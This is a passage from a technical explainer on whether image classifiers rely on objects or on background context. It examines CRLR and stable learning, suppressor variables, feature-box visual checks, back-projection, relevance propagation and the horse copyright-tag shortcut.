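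A missing visual word causes a different failure. If no visual word responds to noses, grass is the only feature in the first example. There is nothing to balance it against, so all the images keep equal weights and the difference stays at 0.6. This violates the assumption that the measured features include every confounder. The features in CRLR could easily violate it too, since SURF records no colour and the algorithm cannot balance images on the brown of a dog's coat.

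Treating every other word as a confounder also causes a problem when those words lie on the dog. The nose and the fur both appear in a photograph because the dog does, so neither is a confounder of the other in the ordinary sense. CRLR still weights the pictures to make the two unrelated, which means raising the weights of pictures that show only one of them. If noses and fur occurred together as often as noses and grass do in the first table, this alone would reduce the effective sample size from 100 images to 64 without removing any influence of the background.

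### From CRLR to stable learning

CRLR belongs to a line of work called stable learning. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the shared method as reweighting the training samples until the features are statistically independent, then fitting a model to the weighted samples. One of its examples is *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, which Kuang, Cui and colleagues also published in 2018. In 2022, Cui and Athey presented stable learning as common ground between causal inference and machine learning.

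Two methods from 2020 differ mainly in how they find the weights. DWR, by Kuang and others, minimizes the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of features. For features that are either present or absent, zero covariance is the same condition as equal averages in the treated and control groups, so DWR and CRLR's balancing term have the same target. SRDO, from *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, divides the probability that a combination of features would have if they were independent by its actual probability:

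w(x) = P(x₁)P(x₂)…P(xₚ) / P(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ)

In the first example, the nose and grass each occur in half of the images, so each combination would have a probability of 0.25 if the two were independent. The actual probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so the formula gives the weights in the table, 0.625 and 2.5. To estimate this ratio with many features, SRDO shuffles the values of each feature separately among the samples and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled data from the original.

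SRDO aims at full independence, which is stricter than zero covariance. For example, three words can be uncorrelated in pairs but still dependent if the third occurs exactly when only one of the first two is present. A method that checks only pairs would miss this. In 2021, Zhang and others introduced StableNet, which extends DWR to non-linear dependence and applies it to the learned features of deep networks, but still compares features only two at a time.

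Xu and colleagues supplied the theory for these methods. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

where X stands for all the features. Once the features in S are known, the others do not change the expected label. They prove that, with perfect weights and unlimited data, every feature outside this set gets a coefficient of exactly zero. For a feature inside the set they prove less. Some choice of weights gives it a non-zero coefficient, but another choice may not, although they expect this to be very rare.

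The proof is for weighted least squares, so it applies to CRLR's logistic regression only by analogy. It doesn't require a linear relation between features and label, which gives a second reason to balance, besides the effect of penalties. If the label depends on the product of three features, a weighted sum can't represent that product, and an irrelevant feature that is correlated with the part the sum misses can pick up a weight. Making the features independent removes that correlation.

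The theory also requires covariate shift, meaning that only the frequencies of the feature values change between training and test, while the probability of the label given the features stays the same. The second nose-and-grass example violates this requirement because selection changed the share of dogs within each row. In those 400 images, grass improves the prediction even when the nose is known, so it belongs to the minimal stable variable set of the training data, and a perfect algorithm would keep it.

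Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their own simulation. They selected samples by comparing the irrelevant features with the noise-free outcome, which depends only on the relevant features. The simulation had ten features, five of them relevant, and 10,000 samples. DWR and SRDO identified the relevant five better than eight other methods, including the lasso, and made smaller errors on new data. All the methods did worse as the link between the outcome and the irrelevant features grew stronger. DWR failed when this link was strong and the outcome was a complicated function of the features, while SRDO did much better.

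Two further conditions are hard to meet with photographs. Every combination of feature values must have a positive probability in training, a condition that fails if dogs never appear off grass. The test images must also stay within the range of the training images, and a dog in an entirely new context may fall outside it. With limited data, part of the error in the coefficients shrinks as the number of samples grows, but the rest shrinks only as the image weights become more accurate, so adding more photographs of dogs on lawns would do little to reduce it.

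The minimal stable variable set is defined by prediction, not causation. It consists of the label's direct causes when the label is a function of some features plus noise independent of all the features. Xu and colleagues give this as a typical case, but it does not cover a dog and its nose, because the nose is an effect of the dog. So even under ideal conditions, a non-zero weight shows only that a feature adds to the prediction.

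### Suppressor variables

A feature can improve a prediction even if it has no relation to the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest and a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance. In symbols,

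x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

and subtracting one from the other gives x₁ − x₂ = y. The best classifier has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took the size of the weights as a measure of relevance would conclude that the second sensor records the signal as strongly as the first, although it doesn't record it at all. The second sensor is a suppressor variable.

Something similar can happen with visual words. Suppose one word responds to both fur and a shaggy rug, while another responds only to the rug's woven edge. If rugs are as common in pictures with dogs as in pictures without, the edge word by itself doesn't help detect dogs. But it indicates how many of the fur-like patches come from the rug, so a classifier can subtract them. The edge word then has a substantial weight, and a drawing would show it on the background.

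In this case the weight is negative, so a list of the highest positive weights would leave it out. But the weight can also be positive. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has an average of 1.5 for one class and −1.5 for the other, while the second channel has the same average for both classes. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives both channels positive weights, and the second channel's weight is twice the first's. Adding the second channel raises the correlation between the score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

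The ratio of two to one depends partly on units. The values in the second channel vary much less, and a feature with a small range needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its channel gives about 1.8 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the first channel ranks higher, as expected. It makes sense to scale the weights of visual words in the same way, since a rare word varies less than a common one. But scaling doesn't reduce the suppressor's weight to zero, and in a vocabulary of 1,000 words a suppressor could still rank above many words that do predict the label.

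Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the best weights for a general version with two features. The noise in the features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only the first feature is related to the class. The weights are in the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

so the suppressor has a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With one set of values that they use, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size.

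They then applied common explanation methods to this classifier. Several, including LIME, permutation importance and SHAP, assign importance to the suppressor. LIME fits a simple linear model around one image, permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists such methods, which it calls suppressor attributors. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) repeats the two-variable example as a problem that still affects common methods.

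These scores are wrong under the definition Wilming and colleagues use, which allows a feature to be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. But they are correct about what the classifier uses, since shuffling the suppressor makes the classifier worse. The examples show that suppressors can get large weights, but not how often this happens. Wilming and colleagues also do not expect real suppressors always to be completely unrelated to the label.

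Balancing doesn't remove suppressors either. When x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, the label y equals x₁ − x₂ for every image, and reweighting the images can't change that. The suppressor belongs to the minimal stable variable set because the prediction is worse without it. If CRLR ranks a background word highly, the word may be a spurious feature that the balancing failed to remove or a suppressor that makes the classifier more accurate. The word's position in the picture doesn't show which it is.

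Haufe and colleagues propose a way to tell which features carry the signal. For a classifier with a single score, they replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the score, and call the result an activation pattern. In their second example, the pattern is correctly zero for the second channel. Three other methods that Wilming and colleagues tested also gave the suppressor exactly zero, and all of them use the correlations in the training data as well as the classifier.

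However, an activation pattern can't replace the weights in a search for context features. Suppose a classifier for the first set of 100 images uses only the nose, with a weight of 1. The covariance with its score is 0.25 for the nose and 0.15 for grass, because grass and noses occur together in those images. The pattern therefore includes grass, even though removing the grass from the images wouldn't change the score.

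## Looking at where the top features fall

The words in the visual vocabulary have no names, so the weights alone don't show whether a word responds to dogs or to lawns. Researchers usually check this by eye. They take the new classifier's k highest-weighted words, choose a photograph, and draw a box around each patch that belongs to one of those words. They then do the same for a baseline classifier in another colour. If the new classifier's boxes lie mostly on the object and the baseline's lie mostly elsewhere, they conclude that the new training method has shifted weight from the context to the object.

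Each step involves a choice that can change the result. A small k keeps the picture readable but leaves out most of the classifier's features. The choice of photographs matters because a close-up of a dog has little background for a box to fall on, and a word gets no box in a photograph where it doesn't occur. A weak baseline makes any classifier compared with it look good. Whoever judges the boxes must decide whether one that crosses the dog's outline counts as on the dog, and may treat the two classifiers differently if they know which colour belongs to which.

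### The photographs used to test CRLR

Shen and colleagues published the best-known check of this kind for CRLR, alongside accuracy figures for ten categories of photograph. *On Image Classification* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper with the same accuracy figures, describes the images in more detail. The researchers searched YFCC100M for pairs of tags, such as "dog" and "beach", and inspected the results to make sure that each picture matched both. This gave 8,420 pictures, with categories ranging in size from 462 (churches) to 1,090 (flowers). They took patches on a regular grid, described them with SURF and sorted them into 500 visual words. For each picture, they recorded only whether each word occurred.

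Three of the five contexts in each category supplied the training images (66, 17 and 17 per cent), the fourth was used to tune the settings, and the fifth was used for testing. The table follows the order of contexts in the 2017 version, and the first training context in each row is the dominant one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a classifier's "dog" answers that are right and the share of the dog pictures it finds. The baselines were logistic regression with and without an L1 penalty, a support vector machine, a small neural network, and the two-step method that selects causal features before training.

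| Category | Training contexts | Test context | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, CRLR | F1, best baseline | F1, CRLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | duck, gull, hawk | parrot | 0.629 | 0.657 | 0.414 | 0.564 |
| Bridge | San Francisco, London, New York | Sydney | 0.644 | 0.617 | 0.450 | 0.472 |
| Car | art, BMW, classic | racing | 0.709 | 0.729 | 0.588 | 0.678 |
| Cat | black, house, kitten | white | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.523 | 0.597 |
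| Church | basilica, Catholic, Gothic | Roman | 0.767 | 0.779 | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| Dog | beach, car, grass | snow | 0.586 | 0.727 | 0.389 | 0.574 |
| Flower | blossom, lily, orchid | tulip | 0.734 | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Horse | dressage, equestrian, jumping | racing | 0.612 | 0.649 | 0.404 | 0.435 |
| Train | diesel, locomotive, metro | steam | 0.624 | 0.647 | 0.448 | 0.479 |
| Tree | Christmas, leaves, palm | spring | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

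CRLR had the best accuracy in all ten categories except bridges, and the best F1 in all except churches. The margins for trees are too small to mean much, but for dogs F1 rose by almost half, from 0.389 to 0.574.

Most of these "contexts" describe the animal rather than its surroundings. Ducks and parrots are kinds of bird, and black and white are cat colours. A classifier that does badly on parrots after training on ducks, gulls and hawks may have learned nothing about the background. The dog contexts most clearly involve a change of scenery, so the dog result is the most relevant to whether the features show the object or its context. Even so, the details are uncertain, because both versions of the paper name the sea as one of the five dog contexts, but the list of images has "home" instead. If the list is right, beaches made up two-thirds of the training pictures of dogs, and the classifier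 would have been more likely to rely on sand than on grass.

### The boxes and the exceptions

Shen and colleagues drew the five highest-weighted words of CRLR in red and those of ordinary logistic regression in green. They printed examples from only four of the ten categories, citing lack of space. They report that most of CRLR's features lie on the main object, while many of logistic regression's are context features. In the dog pictures, they identify CRLR's features as nose, ear and fur.

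They also report exceptions in Figures 3(m) and 3(o), where CRLR still relied on features that are merely correlated with the label. They suggest that the train category may have little bias, which would weaken the effect of the balancing term.

That explanation is doubtful. Shen and colleagues measure a category's bias as the distance between the average features of its training images and those of its test images. The balancing term uses only the training images, so their distance from the test images can't weaken it. A low distance is also compatible with heavy reliance on context. Suppose rails lie under nearly every train, whether diesel, metro or steam. The training and test images then look alike, so the measured bias is low. But balancing needs images of trains without rails to separate trains from rails, and there are hardly any. Shen and colleagues don't name the features in the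 two panels, so this account is only a possibility.

To its credit, the CRLR paper includes pictures that count against its own method. But the figure is weak evidence for a general claim about where CRLR's features lie. The paper reports no count of boxes on and off the object, no object masks, and no raters who were unaware of which classifier had produced which box. It also doesn't explain how the photographs were chosen, and it shows the features of only one of its five baselines. The two-step method also uses balancing, so showing its features would have helped to establish whether joint training affected where they fall.

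The boxes are also hard to interpret because, as the caption points out, one visual word can have several in the same photograph. Shen and colleagues describe their grid only as "8*8". If this means one patch every 8 pixels, a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels has about 3,900 patches, or an average of nearly eight for each of the 500 words. Suppose the fur word has six boxes on the dog and two on a rug. The feature records only whether the word occurs, so erasing all six boxes on the dog would leave its value at 1 and the score unchanged, even though six boxes out of eight look like good evidence for an object feature.

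### How many features would land on the object by chance

Some features will fall on the object even if the ranking is worthless, because the object takes up part of the picture. If it fills a fraction p of the image and five features fall at random, independently of one another, the probability that at least three land on it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five features were placed independently at random, the probability that at least three would land on the object is 32 per cent when the object fills 40 per cent of the image and 68 per cent when it fills 60 per cent. Finding most of the features on a dog is therefore unremarkable for a single close-up. It would mean more if the dog filled a fifth of the frame, where the probability is about 6 per cent. Finding all five on the object would also be stronger evidence, since the probability is 1 per cent when the object fills 40 per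 cent of the image and 8 per cent when it fills 60 per cent.

Two choices in a visual check raise these figures. With p = 0.4, an author who looks at four photographs has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one in which three or more random features land on the object. Drawing several boxes per word has an even larger effect. If each word has three randomly placed boxes, and the judge counts the word as on the object when at least one box is, the probability for a single photograph rises from 32 to 93 per cent.

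The comparison with logistic regression partly answers this objection, because chance should favour both classifiers equally in the same photograph. If the red boxes lie on the dog and the green ones don't, the dog's size can't explain the difference. The difference could still be an accident of the few photographs shown, and we can't tell how likely that is without counts for a larger set. It would help to add boxes in a third colour for five words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

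### What accuracy in a new context adds

The accuracy figures don't depend on anyone's judgement of a picture. If the accuracy and F1 for dogs come from the same test pictures, CRLR found about 18 dogs per 100 pictures, against about 13 for logistic regression, and raised about 11 fewer false alarms. A classifier can find more dogs and raise its F1 by answering "dog" more often, but that can't also reduce its false alarms. For bridges, CRLR had a higher F1 than logistic regression but a lower accuracy. The same arithmetic gives about 3 more bridges found per 100 pictures and about 5 more false alarms.

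Another experiment in the 2017 version supports the link with context. Shen and colleagues tested on the three training contexts but varied the share of the dominant one from 20 to 80 per cent. CRLR and the support vector machine did about equally well when the test mixture matched the training mixture, and CRLR's lead was larger when the dominant context was rarer. In a separate experiment, a quarter of the training pictures showed the object, and the researchers varied that share in the test. When it reached 90 per cent, CRLR's F1 was 0.73, against 0.58 for the baselines. This result is weaker evidence about context, because the researchers changed how often the label occurred.

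So there is reasonable evidence that the dog classifier as a whole depends less on the training contexts than its rivals do. But that evidence concerns all 500 weights together, and it doesn't establish whether the five words in the figure show the dog or its context. Suppose a better training method cuts the weight of grass in the invented dog classifier to zero and changes the constant from −0.70 to −0.30. The score for the dog in snow rises from −0.30 to 0.10, so the classifier now gets it right. The top two words are nose and fur both before and after, so a visual check of those two would have missed the improvement.

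Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to balancing. Shen and colleagues attribute CRLR's advantage to the balancing term, which they call the major difference from ordinary logistic regression. But CRLR also has L1 and L2 penalties, and no baseline combines the two without balancing. The L1 penalty alone brought little or no benefit on the ten categories but a large one on Office-Caltech, a collection of object pictures from four sources, where the researchers trained on one source and tested on another. Average accuracy there was 81.0 per cent for logistic regression, 88.8 per cent with an L1 penalty and 89.5 per cent for CRLR, so nearly all of the improvement was available without trying to find causal features.

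Where the boxes fall may also depend on the settings. Shen and colleagues tried values of λ₁, the strength of the balancing term, from 0.1 to 15. The average F1 changed smoothly and stayed stable over a wide range, but they don't report whether the top five words stayed the same. Because many words in the vocabulary are correlated, different rankings could give similar F1 scores.

### The same check with heat maps

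Deep networks have no visual words to put boxes around, so Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, used heat maps to check StableNet, their reweighting method for deep networks. The maps show the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. To reduce speckle, they averaged the gradients over copies of the picture with random noise added. They chose this technique because its maps depend on what the network has learned and not just on its architecture.

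Zhang and colleagues compared StableNet with an ordinary ResNet-18, which is the same network without the reweighting. In their leading example, most of the training pictures of dogs show them in water. The ordinary network's map is bright on both the dogs and the water, while StableNet's is bright mostly on the dogs. They conclude from further maps that the ordinary network attends to context, but that context makes no decisive contribution to StableNet. JiGen, another method in the comparison, trains a network on jigsaw puzzles made from the pictures, and its maps have bright lines where the pieces would meet. This suggests that the maps reflect differences in training.

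The one advantage of a heat map over boxes for five words is that it covers the whole score. Otherwise, the check is the same as the one for CRLR. The researchers judged the maps by eye, without masks or counts, and gave no rule for choosing the pictures.

StableNet was also more accurate in new contexts. On NICO, a collection of photographs with ten contexts per category, Zhang and colleagues trained on eight contexts and tested on the other two. StableNet reached 59.76 per cent, against 51.71 per cent for ResNet-18 and 57.59 per cent for the next-best method. Some NICO contexts are postures such as "running" or "standing", so this too only partly tests backgrounds.

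Their experiment with MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of photographs, isolates the background better. They paired each digit with a dominant background in training, then made that background dominant for a different digit in the test. When the dominant background appeared in 95 per cent of a digit's images, an ordinary network scored 66.11 per cent and StableNet 75.46 per cent. With random backgrounds, the networks scored 96.93 and 97.35 per cent respectively. Reweighting helped, but StableNet still lost about 22 points when the backgrounds became misleading. The heat maps come from other pictures and networks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest caution about the claim that context contributes nothing decisive.

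### Recent versions of the check

Some recent work on correlated features no longer relies on visual judgement. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) adapt the reweighting used in stable learning to improve importance scores. They balance one target feature at a time because weights that make all features uncorrelated at once are hard to estimate. One of their examples shows that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, can rank irrelevant features highest because they correlate with the relevant ones, as the lasso can.

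Fröhlich and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew which features were relevant and could count how many were ranked correctly, and found that the ranking improved. Stronger reweighting identified the relevant features better but reduced the effective sample size, which made the predictions less accurate. If the same holds for photographs, the settings with the best accuracy may not produce the most trustworthy list of features.

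In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) remove correlations by transforming a network's features during training instead of reweighting the images. They show gradient maps for small photographs, everyday objects and birds beside those of two baselines, and describe their own as sharper and more focused on the object. They also test the maps without relying on visual judgment, by deleting the pixels marked as important and measuring how fast accuracy falls. It fell faster for their network than for the baselines. However, they report this test only for MNIST, whose digits have a plain background, so it can't separate object from context. A faster fall may also mean that the network handles missing pixels less well.

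Researchers also use Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heat map built from a network's late-layer features. *Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) improves on the usual procedure by taking its maps from randomly selected test pictures. The baseline's maps often highlight the background, such as the grass around a cat that the baseline may label "dog", while the new method's maps highlight the animal. By contrast, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows maps for pictures that the baseline got wrong and the new method got right, so the selection itself favours the new method.

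Papers also differ on what makes a good map. Karkehabadi and colleagues count a more concentrated map as better. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* favors a more spread-out map of a bird, which covers the wings, beak and feet, over the baseline's map, which covers a narrow region. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) likewise treats broader regions as a sign of a more robust network. Either preference may be reasonable for a particular method, but a researcher who chooses one only after seeing the maps can count almost any difference from the baseline as an improvement. A broader map is also more likely to include some of the background.

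## Measuring how much of the evidence lies on the object

A visual check relies on someone's judgement of where a few boxes fall. Alternatively, we can divide the classifier's whole score among the parts of the picture, then total the shares inside the object and those outside it separately. This calculation also includes the low-ranked features that a drawing of the top five leaves out.

### Dividing the score among patches

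For visual words, this calculation is called back-projection. It splits each word's contribution to a picture's score evenly among the patches that belong to the word, then adds up the shares separately for patches inside and outside the object's box.

In the invented picture of a dog on grass, the nose and fur together contribute 0.40 and the grass 0.60. If the nose and fur patches all lie on the dog and the grass patches all around it, 40 per cent of the positive evidence is on the dog. In the snow picture, the figure is 100 per cent for the same classifier with the same weights. A general claim about the classifier therefore needs an average over many pictures. The constant b belongs to no patch, so a researcher has to leave it out or spread it over the picture.

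Splitting a word's contribution evenly among its patches is exact when the feature is the word's share of all patches. For example, if an image has 1,000 patches and the fur word has a weight of 3, each fur patch adds 0.003 to the score. If the feature records only whether the word occurs, as in CRLR's photographs, the even split is just a convention. Fur patches on a dog then get a share of the contribution even if a single patch of the same word on a rug would be enough to keep the score unchanged.

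Uijlings and colleagues used back-projection with a support vector machine, which scores a new picture by comparing it with stored training pictures. The contribution of word *i* is

cᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼ tⱼ min(xᵢ, zᵢⱼ)

where xᵢ is the amount of the word in the new picture and zᵢⱼ is the amount in training picture *j*. The minimum is the amount that the two pictures have in common. The factor tⱼ is 1 if the training picture shows the class and −1 if it doesn't, and αⱼ is the importance of that training picture. Sharing a word with boat pictures thus raises the score for "boat", and sharing it with other pictures lowers it. Once the new picture has more of the word than a training picture, further patches add nothing to that term, so the even split is a convention here too.

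### Boats recognised by water

In the highest-scoring boat pictures, the water and sky raised the score, most consistently along the horizon. The boats lowered it overall, because the hulls lowered it by more than the ropes and masts raised it. The total for a region is more informative than single patches, which are hard to interpret because neighbouring patches of plain sky had an erratic mix of positive and negative contributions. For cats, most of the positive evidence came from the fur, and for cars it came from outlines and inner edges such as the roof, wheels, lights and grille.

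To test this on the whole collection, Uijlings and colleagues ranked the test pictures for each class by the contributions from inside the object's box, by those from outside it, and by the total. They measured each ranking by its average precision, which is found by taking the share of pictures so far that show the class, at each picture in the list that shows it, and averaging these shares. If the only two boat pictures in a collection rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75.

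For boats and bottles, the surroundings gave a better ranking than the object. For eight classes, including dogs, cars, bicycles, motorbikes and people, the object alone did as well as the whole picture, so the classifier had apparently learned to ignore the surroundings. The amount of training data also mattered. In the smaller collection with masks, which had about a fifth as many training pictures, the surroundings also gave better rankings for cows, sofas, birds and chairs. The researchers infer that a context's appearance is easier to learn than an object's. If so, small training sets like the one for CRLR make reliance on context more likely.

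Even when the object filled only 5 to 20 per cent of the picture, its features gave a better ranking than those of the surroundings for twelve of the twenty classes.

They then trained new classifiers that received the object's location. The ordinary classifier, which counts visual words in the whole picture and in three horizontal strips, had a mean average precision of 0.54 over the twenty classes. Counting words separately for the object and its surroundings raised this to 0.68, and dividing the object into its interior and border raised it to 0.73. With masks, the three figures were 0.44, 0.62 and 0.69. The patches were the same each time, so the improvement comes from the location information. So few visual words are specific to objects that a classifier can't tell from the words alone which patches belong to the object.

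These figures are an upper limit because people had marked the objects' locations in the test images. On an older Pascal dataset, known locations raised mean average precision by 0.20, but a system that had to detect the objects automatically gained only 0.04.

Separating interior from border also showed what kind of object evidence the classifiers used. They recognised cats, cows, dogs and sheep mainly by the texture of their fur, and the border added little. For aeroplanes, the border alone was as good as the whole object, but the border patches also include some sky.

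### An earlier result on four classes

Zhang and colleagues (2007) took images of bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people and separated the patches inside the marked objects from those in the background. The background patches alone were often enough to identify the class in the easier of their two test collections, but they were much less informative in the harder one, and close to useless there for bicycles. In both collections, a classifier that used only the object patches did better than one that also used the background.

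They also replaced the background patches of each picture with those of another picture chosen at random. A classifier trained on the original pictures did much worse on the altered ones. It may have relied on the usual backgrounds, but the altered pictures were also harder to classify, since a classifier both trained and tested on them did badly too. A better test is to train on the altered pictures and test on the originals. A classifier trained this way did about as well as one trained on the originals, so the link between background and class had apparently helped little.

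The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Uijlings and colleagues also found that the classifier ignored the surroundings for these four classes, and for four others. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the object's location is known, because someone has to mark the object before a researcher can discard the background patches. When the location was known, Uijlings and colleagues also found that the surroundings add little for most classes. They found a substantial benefit from context only when the location was unknown, and then mainly for classes that Zhang and colleagues had not included.

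### Relevance propagation

Back-projection needs a score that is a sum over visual words. Deep networks have many layers between the pixels and the score, so a heat map requires a way to pass the score back through all of them. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this one layer at a time. It starts with the score itself and gives each unit a share of the relevance of every unit it feeds into:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

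Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* adds to the input of unit *j*, which is the value of unit *i* times the connecting weight. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs add 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the score.

The rule can produce very large values when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If the unit has a relevance of 6, inputs of 3 and −1 receive 9 and −3, but inputs of 10 and −9 receive 60 and −54. One remedy is to add a constant to the size of the denominator, but then the pixel relevances no longer add up exactly to the score. Another is to treat positive and negative inputs separately. A common version gives the positive inputs a total of twice the unit's relevance and the negative inputs a total of minus the unit's relevance, so inputs of 3 and −1 receive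 12 and −6. The same classifier can therefore have different heat maps depending on the rule.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, extended the method to Fisher vectors, which refine the bag of visual words by recording how the patches differ from each entry in the vocabulary as well as how often they match it. They compared a Fisher-vector classifier with a deep network on Pascal photographs from 2007. To check the Fisher-vector classifier's heat maps, they replaced regions with random content, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the maps contained information about what affected the score.

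To measure the use of context, they divided the mean relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the mean inside it:

μ = (R_out / N_out) / (R_in / N_in)

R_out and R_in are the total relevance outside and inside the box, and N_out and N_in are the corresponding numbers of pixels. They interpret a high outside-inside ratio as heavy use of context and a low one as a focus on the object. They warn that any background inside the box, such as the sky around an aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off, counts as part of the object.

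The Fisher-vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, followed by chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which often appear in the same room. The ratio was low for sheep, but the heat maps show that the Fisher-vector classifier used the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape, while the deep network mainly used the outline. The ratio can't distinguish these two strategies because the wool and the outline both lie inside the box.

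For boats, most of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance fell on the water below them, which agrees with the back-projection result from a different classifier. In further examples, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that boats below the horizon received negative relevance, as did a person standing in front of the water. The Fisher-vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. For the deep network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat.

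Bach and colleagues concluded that deep networks classify by the object and ignore its context, but later experiments found that deep networks also use backgrounds. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the comparison, they used a different propagation rule for each classifier. They also spread the relevance of each Fisher-vector patch evenly over its pixels, which blurs the map across the edge of the box. These choices could explain part of the difference in the ratios, although a blurred edge can't explain the reaction to the shipwreck.

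### The copyright tag

The Fisher-vector classifier and the deep network had nearly the same average precision for horses, 80.45 and 81.60 per cent. But in one picture, Bach and colleagues found almost all the relevance of the Fisher-vector classifier in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag. The average heat map for the class was bright in the same corner.

According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and many of these came from the same online collection of horse photographs. The tag was in both the training and test pictures, so it improved the test result. When the researchers removed it from a picture of a horse, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier classified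 it as a horse. These interventions are stronger evidence than the heat map because they show that both removing and adding the tag changed the classification.

Researchers had used this photograph collection for years without noticing the tags. To find similar cases without inspecting thousands of heat maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heat map for every picture in a class, shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells and links it to the most similar maps. It then looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few outside it. A person looks at each group and decides what its pictures have in common.

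For horses, the method found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it lay on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. These groups did not appear when the researchers applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, probably because the tag covers so few pixels.

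SpRAy also found that the deep network had learned to use the padding around photographs of aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, these strips were mostly plain blue. Filling them differently strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the problem when they looked through the heat maps of all twenty classes by hand.

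Aeroplanes were among the classes with the lowest outside-inside ratios for this network. A low class average therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on something outside the object in some pictures. SpRAy can find those pictures, but it compares the maps cell by cell, so it is probably better at finding a tag that is always in the same corner than a patch of grass whose position varies.

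### What the ratio leaves out

Even for a single picture, the outside-inside ratio can make a heat map look object-centred when most of the evidence is context. In an invented example, a picture has 10,000 pixels, and the object's box covers 2,000 of them. The box holds 30 units of relevance and the other 8,000 pixels hold 70, so 70 per cent of the evidence is context. The mean relevance per pixel is 0.015 inside the box and 0.00875 outside, which gives a ratio of 0.58.

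Both figures are correct. If the box covers a fraction a of the picture and holds a fraction s of the relevance, then

μ = ((1 − s) / s) × (a / (1 − a))

and the ratio is 1 when the box holds exactly as much relevance as its area would lead one to expect. A value below 1 means that the evidence is denser on the object than elsewhere. It does not mean that most of the evidence is there.

| Box as share of picture | Relevance inside the box | Outside-inside ratio |
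|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 70% | 1.71 |

The first row has the lowest ratio in the table, although 90 per cent of its relevance lies outside the box. In the last row, most of the relevance is on the object, but the ratio suggests heavy use of context. Judging whether a classifier would still work in a new setting requires the share at least as much as the ratio, because a large background can supply most of the score even if each of its pixels contributes little.

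Lapuschkin and colleagues define the ratio slightly differently, counting only pixels with positive relevance, and this can change the result greatly. In the invented picture, suppose the 30 units inside the box lie on 600 pixels, the 70 units outside it lie on a tag of 200 pixels, and all other pixels have zero relevance. The average relevance per counted pixel is then 0.35 outside the box and 0.05 inside it, so the new ratio is 7, compared with 0.58 under the original definition. If the 70 units were spread over 7,000 pixels of grass instead, the new ratio would be 0.2. The revised ratio is therefore useful for detecting relevance concentrated on a small tag, but it can miss relevance spread over a large lawn.

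Neither version handles negative evidence well. If a boat has 30 units of positive relevance and 50 of negative, and the water has 70 positive units, the boat has 30 per cent of the positive relevance even though it lowers the score by 20 units overall. Reporting the net total for each region, which back-projection allows, would show this.

### Other localisation scores

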